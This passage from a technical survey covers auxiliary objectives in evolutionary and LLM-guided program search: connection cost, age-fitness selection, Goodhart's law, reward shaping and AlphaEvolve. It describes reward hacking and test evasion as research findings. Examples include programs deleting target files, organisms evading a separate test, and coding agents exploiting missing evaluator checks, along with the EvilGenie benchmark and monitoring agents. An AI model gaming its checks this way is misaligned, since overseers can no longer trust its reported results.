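Adding size as an objective made the results worse on five of the seven data sets, but on the two energy data sets, formulas with six or seven nodes beat formulas with about 90. Size diversity gave a lower error than f alone on all seven data sets but lost most of the compactness, since formulas could have up to 100 nodes.

The search on f alone used a different algorithm from the other two, so part of its gap with them could come from differences in how programs survive. Zhang and colleagues also dropped runs with an error above 1, which hides each method's worst failures. Still, the size and size-diversity searches used the same algorithm, and the gap between them is large on every data set.

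### Connection cost and modular networks

In neural networks, the equivalent of a program-size objective is a connection cost. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used one in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* to study why so many biological networks are modular, meaning they consist of densely connected clusters with few links between them. A common explanation was that modular networks adapt faster when the environment changes. Clune and colleagues tested whether modularity could instead be a by-product of selection for fewer and shorter connections.

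The main task used a simulated retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and a network had to report whether both sides contained an object. Its task reward was the share of the 256 possible patterns it answered correctly. Its connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections.

Clune and colleagues evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations, with 50 runs for each treatment. They used NSGA-II but applied the connection cost in only 25% of comparisons, chosen at random. In the other 75%, the network with the higher f won whatever its cost. The results were similar when they applied the cost every time.

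| Result on the retina task | f alone | f and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median task reward | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Median modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network.

A rise from 0.98 to 1.0 means going from about five wrong answers to none. Clune and colleagues later needed 50 perfect networks from each treatment for another experiment. This took 110 runs with the connection cost and 320 without it, so about 45% of runs reached a perfect score with the cost and about 16% without it.

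An extra objective can help just by loosening selection, as random noise seemed to do in some of the software engineering tests. Clune and colleagues checked for this by replacing the connection cost with a random number for each network. Both f and modularity were significantly higher with the real cost. They also dropped the cost objective and made mutation remove connections up to ten times as often as it added them, but this did not produce modular networks.

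The connection cost seems to help because it favours modular networks. A separate search for high-scoring networks across all combinations of cost and modularity found perfect ones at almost every combination, so selection on f alone does not favour modular designs. But nearly all the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Networks with fewer connections also have fewer settings to tune, and a mutation in one module is less likely to disrupt another.

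The perfect networks then had to learn a related task, reporting an object on either side instead of on both. Networks evolved with the connection cost needed a median of 3 generations, and those evolved without it needed 65. When the order of the tasks was reversed, the medians were 12 and 222.5. All the networks started with a perfect score on the old task, so starting scores do not explain the difference. But the cost still applied after the switch, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of a modular structure from that of continued selection for low connection cost. The new task also had the same two parts as the old one, and modules should handle that kind of change well.

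A connection cost increased modularity even on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once, though by less. Clune and colleagues report that another group found the same effect when evolving computer chip architectures. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules. Networks evolved with the cost again performed better and adapted faster than those evolved without it, which did not become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

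### Age-fitness selection

An old lineage has had many generations to improve, so it usually outcompetes a new one before the new one has had time to improve. Schmidt and Lipson's age-fitness selection, published in 2011, deals with this by minimising age as a second objective while maximising f. Age is the number of generations since the lineage's first member entered the population as a random candidate. Offspring inherit this age, so reproducing does not make a lineage younger.

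*How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) uses the method to evolve robots. Each generation goes as follows:

1. Start with 30 robots and add a mutated copy of each.
2. Increase every robot's age by one.
3. Add one random robot with an age of zero, making 61.
4. Cut the population back to 30 by Pareto selection on f and age.

Suppose an old lineage in the row of six positions has been stuck at position 2, where f is 3, for 50 generations. A random newcomer arrives at position 4, where f is only 1. Selection on f alone would favour the old lineage, but under age-fitness selection nothing dominates the newcomer because nothing is younger. If its mutated copy reaches position 5 in the next generation, that copy has an f of 5 and an age of 1, so it dominates the old lineage. A newcomer at position 1 would only climb to position 2, where it would replace the old lineage but remain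 at the same local optimum. The method therefore works like repeated restarts, except that the search keeps its best old lineage until a younger one matches it.

Schmidt and Lipson tested age as a secondary objective in symbolic regression and reported a threefold improvement in performance over comparable methods. Their method found the exact target formula more often than a standard algorithm or an earlier method that divides the population into age groups, and it needed fewer settings than the age-group method. It also outperformed both methods on more complex formulas and on data with more variables.

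### Protecting new robot bodies

Random newcomers start from the same low level throughout a run, so they fall further behind as the old lineages improve. Cheney, Bongard and colleagues (2017) avoided this in *Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines*. They evolved the bodies and controllers of soft robots together and measured a robot's age as the number of generations since its body last changed. A robot with a newly mutated body therefore has age zero but keeps everything else it inherited.

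Their reason was that a controller becomes specialised to one body. If a mutation gives a walking robot longer legs, its controller may push too weakly to swing them, and the robot scores lower than its parent. The longer legs might be better once the controller has adapted, but selection on f alone removes them before then.

In 30 runs of 5,000 generations, robots evolved on f alone travelled an average of 21.7 voxels, the small cubes that make up their bodies. With protection for new bodies, they travelled 32.0. New bodies that started out worse than their parents later overtook them an average of 77 times per run with protection, compared with about once per run without it.

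To test whether any second objective of this kind would have helped, Cheney and colleagues also reset the age after changes to the controller instead of the body, which gave new controllers the same protection. New controllers overtook their parents about as often as new bodies had, but the robots travelled only 22.0 voxels, not significantly farther than with no protection. The gain therefore depended on protecting new bodies, which selection had been discarding too early, and not just on extra diversity and a second objective.

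### The cheapest way to score well

Each of these objectives has an extreme that a candidate can reach without getting any better at the task.

| Objective | What it protects | Cheap extreme | Where gains appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program size | Short programs, including partial solutions | A single node | Compactness and computing time, with mixed effects on f |
| Connection cost | Sparse networks | No connections | f, modularity and later adaptation |
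| Age since a random start | New lineages | A random newcomer | f |
| Age since the last body change | New bodies with poorly adapted controllers | A body that keeps changing | f |

The danger depends largely on how easily candidates reach the extreme value of the secondary objective and whether they can stay there. Crossover can reduce a program of any size to one node in a single step, and exact copies of that one-node program are just as small. The networks in the retina experiments could lose at most one connection per mutation, and in most comparisons a network with a low connection cost still had to do better on f. These two limits probably explain why the networks did not collapse as the programs did, although the results when connection cost always counted suggest that the slow loss of connections mattered more.

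Age since a random start is the hardest to exploit. No mutation lowers it, only one newcomer arrives per generation, and that newcomer is a generation older by the next round of selection. (The software engineering tests by Chuan and colleagues included survival time among their seven auxiliary objectives, but without this supply of random newcomers as part of its definition.)

If any change to the body resets a robot's age, the robot can again score well on age through a change too small to matter. This became a problem when Cheney and colleagues increased the maximum body size from 125 voxels to 1,000. They then reset the age only if a mutation changed more than 20% of the voxels, a threshold they chose after trying several. On a harder version of the task, in which neural network controllers responded to feedback, robots travelled 13.9 voxels without protection, 17.2 with the original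 reset and 31.3 with the threshold.

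## How optimising a proxy can defeat the goal

When one-node programs take over a population, small size no longer indicates a useful partial solution, which is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples come mostly from public policy and machine learning, but all four also occur in evolutionary search.

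### Luck in the score

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a high score can come from real quality or from error, and selection favours both. Suppose a search tests each robot controller once, from a random starting position. Some controllers will score well because their starting position was easy.

Let each score M be the sum of a true value G and independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. The winner scores 4. Since G and the noise have the same distribution, each contributes half of the total on average, so the winner's expected true value is 2. In general,

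expected G = M × Var G / (Var G + Var noise)

If the noise has three times the variance of G, the winner's expected true value is only 1.

Selection on M still works here, because a controller that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, while one that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. But it would be a mistake to expect the winner to score 4 again in a second test. An elitist algorithm that never repeats a test relies on the first score, so it can keep a lucky candidate ahead of better ones for the whole run.

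*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount to apply to each score. The discount matters when some candidates have been tested more than others. For example, suppose true values have a mean of zero and the same variance as the test noise. A controller that averages 3 over three independent tests then has an expected true value of 2.25, while one that scored 4 in a single test has an expected true value of 2, so the first is the better choice.

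*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional Goodhart is just the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that something goes unexpectedly wrong. The objection is fair when the noise is normally distributed, because stronger selection still yields more true value.

### Rare but enormous errors

Very large errors are extremely unlikely if errors are normally distributed. Suppose instead that scores are exact except for one candidate in 1,000, which triggers a simulator bug that adds 10 points, and that true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidates that score at least 2 have an average true value of about 2.3, because most of them did not trigger the bug. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average true value to only about 0.13, because about 97% of the candidates that score at least 4 triggered the bug.

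If the proxy's only error were a single bug that added a fixed amount to the score, raising the standard further would start to favour real quality again among the candidates that trigger the bug. Heavy-tailed errors can prevent this, because the chance of an extreme error shrinks so slowly that even a very high score can be more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when a proxy's error is independent of true value, the effect of selecting for high scores depends on the tails of both distributions. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the selected candidates approaches that of the unselected population as the required score rises. If the error has a very light tail, such as that of a normal distribution, and true value has no upper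 limit, the average grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that power-law errors with a heavier tail than true value can make score and true value negatively correlated among the top scores.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems not to hold in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and reaches the same result for light tails. It also gives a heavy-tailed example in which too much optimisation still does harm. A designer should therefore worry more about the largest errors the search could find in a task reward than about the typical error.

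### Extreme candidates, broken causes and adversaries

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of surprises in evolutionary experiments, including one that closely fits this form. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, rewarding low mechanical stress. The simulator calculated stress correctly until the force became too large for the computer to store, and then the number rolled over to zero. Evolution almost immediately produced controllers that exerted enormous forces and received perfect scores.

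In causal Goodhart, a measure is correlated with a goal, but changing the measure doesn't affect the goal. Good walking robots use a lot of energy because walking takes energy, but rewarding energy use could produce robots that thrash about on the spot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no better.

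The extreme case is changing the measurement itself. In one experiment from Lehman and colleagues' collection, programs scored higher the closer their output was to a target stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave every program a perfect score, although they were still broken. Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart in terms of the regulator's action, but in evolution a mutation can have the same effect.

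Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with a different goal. Ofria came close to this with digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and compete. To stop them from evolving faster replication, he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Organisms then evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then replicate faster in the main environment.

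The main environment favoured fast organisms, but the test removed any it detected. Fast organisms that escaped detection therefore spread, without any intention to deceive.

### Three kinds of damage

When an auxiliary objective a differs from the task reward f, using a can harm the search, the choice of final solution, or both. A third problem arises when f itself differs from the intended goal.

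Selection on the proxy a wastes search when it uses up evaluations or removes lineages that would have led to good candidates, as in Jensen's scheduling runs with a helper objective for every job. Choosing the final answer by the true objective f cannot fix this.

Waste is easy to overlook if nobody runs a simpler method on the same budget. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) makes this comparison for searches in which language models write the candidates. It finds that independent sampling, which doesn't build on earlier candidates, can often match evolutionary search while using a fraction of the tokens, the units of text that models process.

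If the algorithm returns the candidate with the best blended score, too large a weight on the proxy *a* can distort the choice. In the row of six, for example, it ranks position 6 ahead of position 5. A safe weight prevents this.

A flawed task reward can distort the result even if the search works perfectly and the final choice ignores a. Suppose position 5 scores 5 only because of a simulator fault, and its true value is zero. A search on f alone gets stuck at the local optimum at position 2, so it never reaches the faulty score and returns a candidate whose true value is 3. Pareto selection crosses the valley and returns the worthless candidate at position 5.

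### Loopholes that evolution has found

Lehman and colleagues collected many examples of flawed task rewards. In one from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk by rewarding their average ground speed over ten seconds. He instead got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of which somersaulted to travel farther. Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

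A reward that replaces a flawed one can also be exploited. Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that could jump. He first rewarded the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. The search found creatures with a heavy head on a long pole, which scored nearly ten times as high without jumping. They fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

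Tests written for human programmers failed in similar ways. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was given a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly. The tests checked whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project with a limit on processor time, it produced programs that slept forever.

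Other searches exploited faults in simulators. William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the evolutionary search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the search found another impossible arrangement, and they ended the collaboration. In the video game Q*bert, an evolution strategy found a bug that let it score nearly a million points without advancing to the next level. The previous record was about 24,000.

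Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. A tall body can cover distance just by falling over, without the coordinated limbs that walking requires. This helps explain why loopholes turn up so often, but we can't estimate their frequency from the paper's 32 stories, because the organisers chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising, and uneventful runs are missing.

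Most of these searches also used ordinary selection on f, so they show the risk of a flawed reward rather than the extra risk from an auxiliary objective. Two cases that used the quality-diversity method MAP-Elites are more relevant. One team disabled a robot arm's gripper, expecting that the arm could then only push a box around. MAP-Elites found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper open and became wedged inside. Another team searched for a walking gait for every combination of foot contact, including one in which no foot ever touched the ground. They thought a gait without foot contact was impossible, but the search found one in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows.

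The elbow-walker is a legitimate solution, and the gripper case was a surprise rather than a software bug. But a search that finds behaviour its designers thought impossible is also likely to find faults they don't know about. Measuring how much an auxiliary objective adds to this risk would require a controlled comparison of searches with and without it, using the same flawed rewards.

### When a proxy is hackable

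Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, state exactly when optimising a proxy could do harm. They study policies, which are rules for choosing actions and correspond to candidates in evolutionary search. A proxy and a true reward are hackable exactly when some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it treats some unequal outcomes as equal but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Small changes in value can also matter. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is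 worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

The main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. On this set, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Random choice is what makes the condition so strict. Consider three policies:

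| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.55, otherwise C | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly, but it ranks the random mixture above B, while the true reward ranks the mixture below B. Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals also occur among policies that make a fresh random choice at each step. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't prevent the reversals.

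The theorem therefore rules out a simplified reward that is safe to optimise over all policies, but one may still exist for an evolutionary search over a finite set, such as strings of 100 bits. Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike. Their proof doesn't guarantee that the reward a designer has written down is such a proxy.

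The definition also implies that any single score that pulls a search through a valley in f is unsafe as a final objective, however useful it is as a guide. To make the step from position 2 to position 3 an improvement, a blended score has to rank position 3 higher although f ranks it lower, which makes the blended score and f hackable. An unhackable score can at most make the two positions tie, as f + a does. Skalse and colleagues take a compatible view of rewards learned from data, which they suggest treating as aids to learning rather than as specifications to optimise.

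*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes its own definition as arguably too strict. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders, but a search may never encounter those two policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts reward hacking only when optimising a proxy makes the true reward lower than a chosen starting policy's. By that standard, a robot that learns to walk a little and also exploits a simulator fault is not reward hacking if it still walks better than the robot the engineers started with.

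### Potential-based reward shaping

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the auxiliary objective, called reward shaping, in which designers add small rewards along the way to guide the learner. These rewards can backfire. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise driving away from it, so the rider circled near the starting point.

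Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which each step subtracts 1 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together add 1, so with no time limit, an agent gets more reward by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

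F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, moving away loses exactly what moving closer gained, so a circle earns nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of added reward could change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

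This guarantee seems to be just what an auxiliary objective needs. The difficulty for evolution appears when the extra rewards are added up over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task. Over three steps from s₀ to s₃, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the start and the end cancels. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general result for N steps:

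shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

When episodes can end in different states, the guarantee holds only if every final state has a potential of zero. The shaping terms then sum to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every candidate that starts at s₀.

For example, a robot might start four steps from its goal, with γ = 1 and the potential Φ equal to minus its distance from the goal. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or falls over, and the final potential is zero in either case.

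| Controller | Extra reward at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Falls over two steps from the goal | 1, 3 | 4 |
| Falls over at the start | 4 | 4 |

An evolutionary algorithm that selects on total return gets no guidance from this shaping. The robot that made it halfway gets the same bonus as the one that fell over immediately. Tournament selection gives the same results as it would without shaping. Selection in proportion to return becomes weaker, because adding 4 points to every return makes the differences between candidates proportionally smaller. If candidates start in different places, the shaping also adds noise, since a robot that starts farther away gets a larger bonus.

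*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that potential-based shaping preserves the order of all policies by return, not just which one is best. This gives a learner a stronger guarantee, but it makes the method useless for a search that selects on total return, because an auxiliary objective can help such a search only by changing the order of some candidates or breaking a tie.

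Shaping can still help a reinforcement learner because the learner can update before the total reward is known. Many such learners keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of how good each action is in each state, and update it after every step. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with suitable Q-values. The potential therefore serves as a set of initial estimates. An evolutionary algorithm that uses only the total reward has no such estimates to improve, but shaping could help if each candidate also learned during its lifetime.

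### Episodes that end early

Designers often cut an episode off after a fixed time. If they don't set the potential of the last state to zero, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the total reward. A robot that stops nearer the goal then scores higher, so the shaping guides selection again, but it is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

Grześ illustrates this with two states where an episode can end. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Their shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the worthless first state has the higher shaped reward for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

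When runs are cut off at a time limit, shaping gives an evolutionary algorithm a weighted sum of the original return and a measure of where the candidate finished, so it carries the same risks as any other blended score. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal and the original reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, robots that run out of time earn more for stopping closer to it. This is essentially the reward that led Lehman and Stanley's hard-maze runs into dead ends.

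Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This restores the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it also removes the guidance that shaping was meant to provide. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only reaching the goal is rewarded, every episode that misses it then has the same return. The paper deliberately allows non-zero final potentials, giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

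### Which remedy addresses which damage

To address these problems, designers commonly choose the final answer by its score on f, fade out the auxiliary objective, stop early or use held-out tests, which play no part in the search.

| Remedy | Wasted search | Distorted choice | Flawed task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the answer by f | No | Yes | No |
| Fade out a | Late in the run | Largely | No |
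| Stop early | Saves evaluations, but may prevent an escape | No | Only if loopholes take longer to find |
| Held-out tests | No | Only if they help choose the answer | Yes, if they don't share the flaw |

Choosing by f takes little computation, but it works only if the algorithm stores good candidates when it finds them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which data a language model should keep in a limited memory. The evaluator didn't check that the amount kept matched the limit, and the search twice found programs that exploited this. In one long run, it also dropped a promising legitimate program from iteration 1,073 and by iteration 1,264 had moved to one that exploited the missing check. The researchers went back to the earlier program and reported it instead. Returning the program with the highest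 f would not have prevented the problem, because the later program had exploited f itself.

Fading out the weight a, as Xu and colleagues' algorithm does, works only if the timing is right. In the row of six, a weight of 1.5 takes the search to position 6. Once the weight drops below 1, position 5 has the higher total and the search steps back to it. But if the weight drops while the search is still at position 3, the search returns to position 2. It would also get stuck if a second valley separated it from the best candidate by the time the weight faded out.

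*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a reinforcement learning method that gradually reduces the shaping reward so that the best policy is unchanged by the end of training. This protects the final objective but doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) lists as unresolved how the speed at which such rewards change relates to the learner's stability.

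Stopping early makes most sense when errors have heavy tails or the reward fails at the extremes, because the true value can then rise at first and later fall. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. If the errors are normally distributed, stopping early only gives up further gains. A designer also needs a separate measurement of the goal to know when to stop. Early stopping assumes that loopholes take longer to find than real solutions, but in Feldt's work on aircraft software, the search found a loophole almost at once.

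Held-out tests address the flawed reward more directly. They also correct for luck, since the winner with a score of 4 should average 2 on fresh tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by AI programming agents, found no outright hack that passed all the tests, including the held-out ones, on clearly specified problems. Held-out tests were less reliable at catching heuristics, which it distinguishes from hacks and which use a rule of thumb instead of a full solution. A failed test also did not prove that a program was a hack.

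These were programming problems, where a new test case can expose a program that has memorised the old ones. But a new test doesn't help if it shares the original fault. If Feldt had tried his controllers on more aircraft in the same simulator, the overflow would have kept giving them perfect scores. To catch such a flaw, the held-out test has to measure the result differently, for instance in another simulator or on a real machine.

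Held-out tests at the end of a run cannot recover the evaluations already wasted on a loophole. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single hack with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread through the population. In its system, Vesper, a separate AI agent reads the code of every candidate that passes evaluation, and any candidate it identifies as a hack is barred from becoming a parent. This addresses a flawed reward and some of the wasted search it causes.

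Another precaution is to limit what the search can change. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when language models could rewrite whole files than when they could make only small, targeted edits. But the software has to enforce the limits. In the memory-management search, markers in the code showed which part the model was supposed to edit, but the software accepted edits outside them.

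A check that runs throughout the search also becomes part of selection. If Vesper's agent misses one kind of hack, candidates with that hack will multiply, as Ofria's organisms did when they passed his test. Ofria eventually solved his problem by dropping the separate test and instead tracking how fast each organism was replicating in the main environment. He removed an organism as soon as it would have outpaced its ancestors.

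## Secondary scores in program search with language models

In a classical evolutionary search, mutation flips a bit or swaps a piece of code in the same way whether the parent scored well or badly. When a language model writes the changes, its prompt can include the parent's scores, so a secondary score can influence which programs the search generates as well as which it keeps.

### How AlphaEvolve works

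Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that Google DeepMind built on this idea. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator. The evaluator runs a candidate program and returns one or more named scores, such as accuracy or speed, with higher always meaning better. Each cycle then goes as follows:

1. The database picks a parent program and a few others to serve as inspiration.
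2. The system writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and some instructions.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a piece of existing code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits to the parent, and the evaluator scores the result.
5. The new program enters the database with its scores.

AlphaEvolve's database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with an island model, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. Its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of model replies per search. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so each evaluation can use around 100 hours of computing. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969.

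### Selection and the prompt

A secondary score can influence which programs the search keeps. If the evaluator returns several metrics separately, Google Cloud's version of AlphaEvolve keeps the best program on each metric and tracks the Pareto front. A program that leads on a secondary metric therefore stays available as a parent even if its task reward f is mediocre.

A secondary score can also influence the search by appearing in the prompt. In one of the white paper's examples, the prompt for improving an image classifier lists an earlier program with an accuracy of 0.796 and a log-loss score of 0.230, and the current program with 0.862 and 0.387. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so it can give the model a clue that accuracy alone would not. If the log-loss score had fallen while accuracy rose, the model might have guessed that the classifier was becoming overconfident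 and edited the code to correct this.

In the Price equation, selection determines the covariance term. The prompt affects the other term, the average difference between parents and their offspring.

Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't affect tournament selection, because the order stays the same, but it may matter when a language model reads the scores. Google Cloud warns that a model may not distinguish 0.00000001 from 0.0000001, and advises developers to rescale scores to a range such as 0 to 100.

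A held-out metric that plays no part in selection still influences the search if the prompt includes it, so a developer who wants an independent check has to keep the metric out of both selection and the prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. These probes gained less on test metrics than expected, and the paper recommends tracking extra metrics that AlphaEvolve does not optimise.

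### Evidence that extra metrics help the main one

Novikov and colleagues report that even when only one metric matters, optimising several "often improves results for the single target metric". They tentatively suggest that programs that score well on different metrics tend to work in different ways, and that showing the model a mix of these programs leads it to propose more varied candidates. For this to happen, selection would have to keep the varied programs and the prompt would have to include them.

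The paper gives no data for this claim. In ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution, the researchers tested matrix multiplication without the evolutionary loop, the background information in the prompt, the automatic improvement of prompts, the freedom to edit the whole file, or the larger language model. Each removal made the results worse, but they did not test replacing several metrics with one. A comparison with FunSearch, which optimises a single metric, can't isolate the effect of using several metrics either, because FunSearch also used smaller models, shorter programs and much less context.

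Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, come closer to testing the effect of the prompt. They evolved programs that search a collection of documents and rank the results. Their baseline, AdaEvolve, shows the model each program's score for ranking quality. Their version also shows it which parts of the program each recent edit changed and how every metric moved, including the number of relevant documents retrieved and tokens used. In the main experiment, selection used ranking quality alone, so the other metrics could affect the search only through the prompt.

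Across twelve data sets, with three runs on each, the new version averaged 0.346 in ranking quality on held-out queries, compared with 0.323 for the baseline. It did better on nine data sets and worse on three, by 26% in the worst case. In an ablation, the extra metrics and the record of which edit changed what each accounted for part of the gain. On circle packing and a signal-processing task, the method did about as well as existing ones.

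The evolved programs also used more tokens per query than the baseline's programs (71,800 compared with 53,700), although token use was among the metrics the model could read. Seeing this metric was evidently not enough to make the model reduce token use while selection rewarded only quality. When Lin and colleagues added token use to the objective, both methods produced programs that used six to seven times fewer tokens, with somewhat lower ranking quality.

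Building on good earlier versions can matter more than adding feedback to the prompt. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran 1,750 searches for better prompts and short programs, separately varying which version the model edited and what feedback it received. Editing the best version so far, rather than the original each time, raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points. Editing the best version with only four failed cases in the prompt also gave accuracy 16 points higher than editing the original with a summary of all the failures. However, the feedback consisted of failed cases rather than secondary metrics. Most of the tasks also required the model to discover a list of hidden rules, which favours any method that builds on earlier progress.

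### Google's advice to developers

Google Cloud's developer guide recommends secondary metrics even for projects with a single goal, because they help AlphaEvolve navigate a complex search space and let the model reason about trade-offs. The guide also recommends partial credit, such as a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, because it says AlphaEvolve ignores programs that receive no score.

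The guide sets a limit of three to five metrics. With more, almost every program is ahead on at least one of them, and the search spends most of its time on parents that lead on trivial or noisy metrics. Jensen had the same problem when he used a helper objective for every job. A simple calculation shows how fast it grows. If 100 programs had random, unrelated scores, the average number that no other program dominates would be:

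| Metrics | Non-dominated programs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

Real metrics are usually somewhat positively correlated, which slows this growth. The limit is therefore plausible as a rule of thumb, but the right number depends on how strong the correlation is.

Google Cloud warns that passing five benchmark scores to AlphaEvolve separately can make programs overfit some of the benchmarks. Passing only the sum produced programs that generalised better to benchmarks outside the search. A likely reason is that keeping the best program for each benchmark preserves tricks that work only on that benchmark. It also gives each program five chances, instead of one, to be kept because of a lucky score.

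This seems to conflict with Boldi and colleagues, who improved a search by splitting the task reward into parts. The results may differ because the four quarters of their chessboard made up the whole task, while five benchmarks are only a sample of the problems a program will later be used on.

All of this advice comes from developers' experience, and the guide gives no measurements to support it. The guide also suggests starting with a single objective, because one score is easier to understand and debug.

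### Reward hacks in 2,300 experiments

Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians published several papers on their discoveries but frequently ran into reward hacking.

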